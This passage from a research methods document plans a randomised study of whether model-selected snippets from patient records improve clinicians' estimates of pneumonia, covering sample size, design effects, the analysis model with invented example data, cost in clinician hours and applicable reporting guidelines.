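Design also explains some of the difference between the intensive care annotators, who changed 5% of their estimates, and the GPs, who changed about 71% of the estimates that differed from the algorithm's. The GPs entered a new percentage every time and saw a precise figure that often contradicted their own, while the annotators used a three-level scale and only reported whether the evidence had affected their estimates. The snippets may also have been less persuasive than a risk score, or contained little that was new to the annotators, but comparing two such different studies can't separate these explanations.

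## A worked study plan with sample size and analysis

A team can test whether model-selected evidence snippets improve clinicians' estimates of pneumonia by comparing the snippets' effect with that of randomly chosen sentences from the same records. Under plausible assumptions, the study needs about 60 clinicians, 120 old, anonymised records and 400 hours of clinicians' time.

### The question and the session

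The primary question is whether snippets, compared with random sentences, raise estimates of pneumonia more for patients who have it than for patients who don't. If they do, the team then tests whether the Brier score improved more with snippets than with random sentences. The team can say that snippets improved the estimates only if both results are positive, because estimates can separate the two groups of patients better without becoming more accurate.

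Each record ends at the moment staff ordered a chest X-ray for a possible infection. Before the study, a clinician removes records that already state the diagnosis, and a blinded panel decides whether each remaining patient had pneumonia at that moment. The team selects 60 patients with pneumonia and 60 without, and tells annotators that about half the patients have pneumonia.

In each session, the annotator reads a record for up to five minutes and types a probability of pneumonia from 1% to 99%. The software then shows three sentences under the heading "Text from this patient's record", and the annotator types a probability again. The snippet arm shows the three sentences that the system ranks highest, excluding near-duplicates, and the control arm shows matched random sentences. Neither arm shows a risk figure.

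The software copies the sentences verbatim in both arms, so annotators can't tell from the style which arm they are in. Because the study uses only copied sentences, its result will not apply to generated text. A team that wants to test generated snippets should have the same model reword the random sentences too.

### Sessions needed to detect changed estimates

Suppose the team only wants to know whether snippets change estimates more often than random sentences do. For two groups of independent sessions, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give this formula:

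sessions per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of sessions with a changed estimate in the two arms. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power). The term in square brackets is the random variation in a yes-or-no outcome. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of sessions needed.

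If estimates change in 12% of sessions with snippets and 5% with random sentences, the sum in brackets is 0.1056 + 0.0475 = 0.1531. The team then needs 7.85 × 0.1531 / 0.0049, or 246 sessions per arm, which we round to about 250.

Both percentages are uncertain. The 12% comes from McInerney and colleagues, who recorded a change in at least one of three diagnoses in 7 of 58 sessions. The pneumonia diagnosis changed in only 3 of the 58, or 5%, which is the same as the rate assumed for the control arm. Nobody has measured the control rate. If it were 8%, the team would need 880 sessions per arm, and if it were 3%, only 131.

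Naqvi and colleagues advise against taking the expected effect from a pilot study. They recommend using pilots to estimate variability, recruitment and dropout, and planning the study around the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If the study uses a percentage scale, the team needs to define "changed", since many annotators will adjust an estimate by a point or two. The team could count only moves across 30% or 70%, which would roughly match the older three-level scale.

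### The design effect

The formula assumes that every session is independent, but some clinicians change their minds more readily than others. Twelve sessions from one clinician therefore provide less information about clinicians in general than one session from each of twelve. When each clinician works in only one arm, the team can correct for this by multiplying the sample by the design effect:

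design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of sessions per clinician, and ICC is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation between sessions that comes from differences between clinicians. With 12 sessions per clinician and an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1. The required sample size therefore rises from 246 to about 520 sessions per arm, or 44 clinicians per arm.

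The ICC of 0.1 is also an assumption. A standard calculation from the intensive care annotators' counts gives about 0.03, but four people are far too few for a reliable figure. The design effect would be 1.3 with an ICC of 0.03 and 3.2 with an ICC of 0.2. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* warns that simple design-effect corrections need care when samples are small or outcomes are rare, and suggests estimating power by simulation in those cases.

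The team will need fewer clinicians if each one works in both arms. *Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) shows that if each group of observations is split equally between the arms, the design effect falls to about 1 − ICC. The paper covers patients grouped by hospital, but the same reasoning applies to sessions grouped by clinician. A clinician who often changes estimates will do so in both arms, so this tendency cancels out when the team compares the arms. With an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 0.9, and the study needs about 222 sessions per arm, which takes 37 clinicians in total instead of 88.

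Vierron and Giraudeau derived their formula for continuous outcomes, so it is only approximate for a rare yes-or-no outcome. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* gives an example with a smaller saving. For the same power, a study needed 2,144 readings when all readers used both imaging tests and 2,700 when each reader used only one.

An annotator who works in both arms may skim three informative sentences just after reading three useless ones. This would probably make the snippets look less effective than they are. The team can randomise the order of sessions and check whether the difference between the arms shrinks from the first session to the twelfth.

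### Why discrimination needs its own calculation

To measure discrimination, the team has to compare the snippets' effect on estimates between patients with and without pneumonia. Counting changed estimates doesn't measure it. The comparison is an interaction, so detecting it takes four times as many sessions as detecting an average effect of the same size with the same variation.

The number of patients matters too, because snippets will be informative for some patients and useless for others. If the two arms share the same patients equally, the uncertainty in discrimination is approximately:

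standard error² = 16σ² / N + 4τ² / J

N is the number of sessions and J is the number of patients. The symbol σ is the standard deviation of second estimates after accounting for everything else in the analysis, and τ is the standard deviation of the snippets' effect across patients. Both standard deviations are in log odds. Adding clinicians reduces the first term, but only adding patients reduces the second.

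Suppose the smallest gain in discrimination worth detecting is 0.5 in log odds. A system would achieve this if, compared with random sentences, it raised a clinician's estimated probability of pneumonia from 50% to 56% for a patient who has it and lowered the estimate from 50% to 44% for a patient who doesn't. For 80% power, the standard error must be no larger than 0.5 divided by 2.8, or 0.18. If σ is 1 and τ is 0.5, the requirements are as follows.

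| Patients | Sessions needed in total |
| --- | --- |
| 24 | Impossible with any number |
| 60 | 1,054 |
| 120 | 681 |
| 240 | 578 |

With 24 patients, the number in the intensive care study, power could never exceed about 69%, however many clinicians took part. Increasing the number of patients from 60 to 120 reduces the sessions needed by hundreds. A further increase to 240 would remove only about 100 more sessions and double the panel's work. The team chooses 120 patients and 720 sessions, which gives a power of about 82%. The 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.34 on either side of the result, so a measured gain of 0.5 would be compatible with a true gain between about 0.16 and 0.84.

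These figures depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for snippets. If it were 1.5, the study would need 1,531 sessions. The team should first run a pilot of about 60 sessions with other patients, then simulate the full study with the variation it finds. The simulation should also let clinicians differ in how much they benefit from snippets, which the formula does not account for. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used data from a previous trial to simulate their GPT-4 trial and set a target of 225 completed cases, as described in *From Tool to Teammate*, an earlier report of the trial.

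### Assigning records to clinicians

Each of the 60 clinicians judges 12 patients, and six clinicians judge each patient, three in each arm. Software can shuffle the 120 records three times, each time dividing them into ten lists of six pneumonia patients and six others. Two clinicians receive each list. One sees snippets for three of the pneumonia patients and three of the others, and random sentences for the rest. The second sees the reverse.

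Twenty clinicians therefore cover every record once in each arm, and the software reshuffles the records for the next twenty. After three rounds, all 60 clinicians have a list, and no clinician sees the same patient twice. The order of a patient's snippets rotates among the three clinicians who see them.

Imaging studies often have the same person read each case twice instead. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 radiologists each read 30 prostate scans, half with AI and half without, then read them again with the conditions switched after a four-week washout period. The snippet study needs no washout period because different clinicians judge the two versions. Having every clinician judge every patient, which *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* calls a fully crossed design, would be impractical because each clinician would have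 to read 120 long records, even with only one session per patient.

Some clinicians will drop out. Everett and colleagues limited sessions to an hour and had to exclude 38 unfinished cases, about 13% of the total. A snippet study can avoid some of these losses by letting clinicians return to finish a list and giving the remaining records to a replacement if they don't.

### What to log and what to fix in advance

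The software logs which notes each annotator opened and for how long, when they made each estimate, which sentences appeared and in what order, and the version of the retrieval system. If the snippets had no effect, the team could use these logs to check whether annotators had already opened the notes the snippets came from. At the end, each annotator guesses which sessions contained model-selected text.

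Before the first session, the team stores every snippet and random sentence, and publishes a protocol that fixes:

- the wording of the question and the cut-off in each record
- the panel's diagnoses, which stay hidden from annotators and from anyone running the sessions
- discrimination in log odds as the primary outcome, and the Brier score as the next test
- the number of sessions, with no early stopping because a result looks good
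- the rules for unfinished sessions and replacement clinicians

The main analysis keeps every completed session in its assigned arm. The protocol should also specify any repeat analysis, such as one that excludes estimates of 1% or 99%.

### The analysis model

A regression can estimate the effects of the snippets while allowing for the first estimate:

second estimate = β₀ + β₁ × first estimate + β₂ × snippets + β₃ × pneumonia + β₄ × snippets × pneumonia + clinician + case + error

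Both estimates are in log odds. "Snippets" is 1 in the snippet arm and 0 in the control arm, and "pneumonia" is 1 if the panel found pneumonia and 0 if not. Their product is 1 only when the annotator saw snippets for a patient with pneumonia, and we use its coefficient, β₄, to answer the primary question.

The clinician and case terms are random effects. The clinician term accounts for clinicians who tend to give higher second estimates than others, and the case term accounts for records that lead most clinicians to raise or lower their estimates. Treating both as random samples lets the team generalise to other clinicians and cases. Everett and colleagues used a random effect for clinicians but fixed effects for their six cases, which limits their formal conclusion to those cases.

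The model should also let the effect of snippets vary between patients and between clinicians. Leaving out the variation between patients would drop the second term of the standard error formula and make the standard error too small. Random effects also need enough groups. For multicentre trials with yes-or-no outcomes, *Including random centre effects in design, analysis and presentation of multi-centre trials* recommends random effects when there are at least 20 centres with few patients in each. This study has 60 clinicians and 120 patients.

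### Running the model on invented results

The table gives eight invented sessions, two for each of four patients. A different clinician completed each session.

| Patient | Pneumonia? | Text shown | First estimate | Second estimate | First, log odds | Second, log odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | No | Random | 20% | 20% | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| L | No | Random | 50% | 40% | 0 | −0.41 |
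| M | Yes | Random | 20% | 30% | −1.39 | −0.85 |
| N | Yes | Random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| K | No | Snippets | 20% | 20% | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| L | No | Snippets | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| M | Yes | Snippets | 20% | 50% | −1.39 | 0 |
| N | Yes | Snippets | 50% | 80% | 0 | +1.39 |

Eight sessions are too few to estimate random effects, so the example leaves them out. First estimates are the same in every group, so the coefficients for the snippets come directly from the average second estimates. For patients without pneumonia, the average is −0.90 with random sentences and −0.69 with snippets, so β₂ is 0.20. For patients with pneumonia, the average is −0.42 with random sentences and +0.69 with snippets, a difference of 1.12. Subtracting β₂ from this difference gives β₄, the discrimination added by the snippets, which is about 0.91. All differences are calculated from unrounded values.

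| Quantity | Question it answers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β₂ | How much do snippets raise estimates when the patient does not have pneumonia? | +0.20 |
| β₄ | How much discrimination do snippets add? | +0.91 |
| β₂ + β₄/2 | How much persuasion do snippets add? | +0.66 |
| β₁ | How closely do second estimates follow first estimates? | 0.83 |
| β₃ | How do second estimates differ between patients with and without pneumonia in the control arm? | +0.47 |

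For a clinician who starts at 50%, the fitted model predicts a second estimate of 78% with snippets if the patient has pneumonia and 47% if not. With random sentences, the predictions are 54% and 42%. The Brier score improves from 0.295 to 0.145 with snippets and to 0.235 with random sentences. In a full study, results like these would support the claim that the snippets improved estimates, provided the confidence intervals excluded zero.

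The β₃ coefficient needs more caution than the others because the team assigned the text at random, but not the disease. First estimates will usually be higher for patients with pneumonia, so part of β₃ may reflect how the model adjusts for those estimates rather than anything annotators learned from a second look.

### Cost in clinician hours

Published times give a rough idea of how long the study would take. McInerney and colleagues' annotators took almost 3 minutes to read a record before answering any questions, so 720 sessions would require about 36 hours for reading alone. Everett and colleagues report an average of 631 seconds per case when the AI answered first and 688 seconds when the physician answered first. Physicians completed about 3.4 to 4 cases in one hour, including the introduction.

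Those physicians read short written cases and wrote out diagnoses and reasons, while snippet annotators would read longer records but only type two numbers. The table is based on the assumption that these differences cancel out. The times for screening and panel work are guesses to check in the pilot.

| Task | Basis | Clinician hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main study | 720 sessions, 3.4 to 4 per hour | 180–212 |
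| Pilot | 60 sessions at the same pace | 15–18 |
| Removing records that state the diagnosis | 160 records, 10 minutes each | 27 |
| Reference diagnoses | Two readers for 120 records and a third for 24, 20 minutes each | 88 |
| Likelihood ratios for the snippets | Three readers for 120 records, 10 minutes each | 60 |
| Total | | 370–405 |

Everett and colleagues offered $100 an hour to residents and $199 to senior physicians. At an average of $150 an hour, clinicians' time would cost about $56,000 to $61,000, excluding software, data access and research staff. Each annotator would work for three to three and a half hours, preferably over several sittings.

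### What to cut first

If money is short, the team should make cuts in the order shown and stop as soon as the study is affordable.

| Cut | Hours saved | Conclusion lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood ratios for the snippets | 60 | Whether annotators responded in proportion to the evidence |
| A third of the sessions | 60–71 | A dependable test of discrimination |
| The reference panel | 88 | Whether the new estimates were more accurate |
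| The control arm | 90–106 | Whether the content of the snippets caused the changes |

Cutting 240 sessions lowers the power from 82% to 69% for detecting a gain in discrimination of 0.5. The study could still detect an average rise of about 0.3 log odds in estimates, so it could show that snippets are persuasive but might miss that they are informative.

The team should keep all 60 clinicians and give each 8 patients, rather than cut to 40 clinicians with 12 patients each. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* concludes that adding people to psychology experiments increases power more than adding trials per person. Keeping more clinicians also makes the results depend less on a few unusual ones.

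The last two cuts save the most but defeat the purpose of the study. Without a panel, the team would have to use billing codes or extracted labels, and dropping the control arm would make the study a larger version of the intensive care study. A team that can't afford both the panel and the control arm should run a smaller study of whether snippets change estimates, and not claim to have tested accuracy.

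### Which reporting guidelines apply

The best-known guideline for early clinical tests of AI is DECIDE-AI, which Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) published as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Strictly, it covers only live use, where the decisions affect patients' care, so a study of old records falls outside its scope. Several of its items are still useful here:

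- how the team recruited and trained clinicians, and how it decided on their number
- the system's version, its inputs and how the screen displayed its output
- how often clinicians disagreed with the system or changed their minds because of it
- the system's errors, and whether clinicians' use of it changed with experience

The DECIDE-AI item on changed minds is the closest match, since the shift measures that. The items on harm to patients and on fitting the system into hospital work will apply only when the team tests the system on a ward. DECIDE-AI treats a comparison group as optional because early live studies mostly look for problems with safety and use. Vasey and colleagues also note that small studies usually lack the power to establish efficacy once researchers allow for differences between patients and between users, so following the checklist doesn't ensure that a study is large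 enough.

A randomised study of old records should start with the two general guidelines for trials, both updated in 2025. *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* lists what a protocol should contain, and *CONSORT 2025 statement* does the same for the final report. Their AI extensions, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, add details such as how the system handles inputs, what skills its users need and which errors it made. DECIDE-AI covers early live evaluation. No 2025 or 2026 guideline appears to have replaced it, and *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review from October 2026, still names it for that purpose.

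Two newer checklists cover narrower topics. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) is relevant if a language model selects or writes the snippets. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) covers explanations of AI output, so it would matter more if the screen also showed votes or risk figures. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* found 27 AI-specific guidelines and checklists published from 2020 to 2025.

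*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* found that studies of AI for glaucoma generally followed DECIDE-AI's general items but fell short on the AI-specific ones, particularly those about how people used the system. Those details would matter most in a snippet study. A team can't reconstruct what annotators saw or how long they looked at it after the sessions end, so it should check the logging software against the DECIDE-AI checklist during the pilot.
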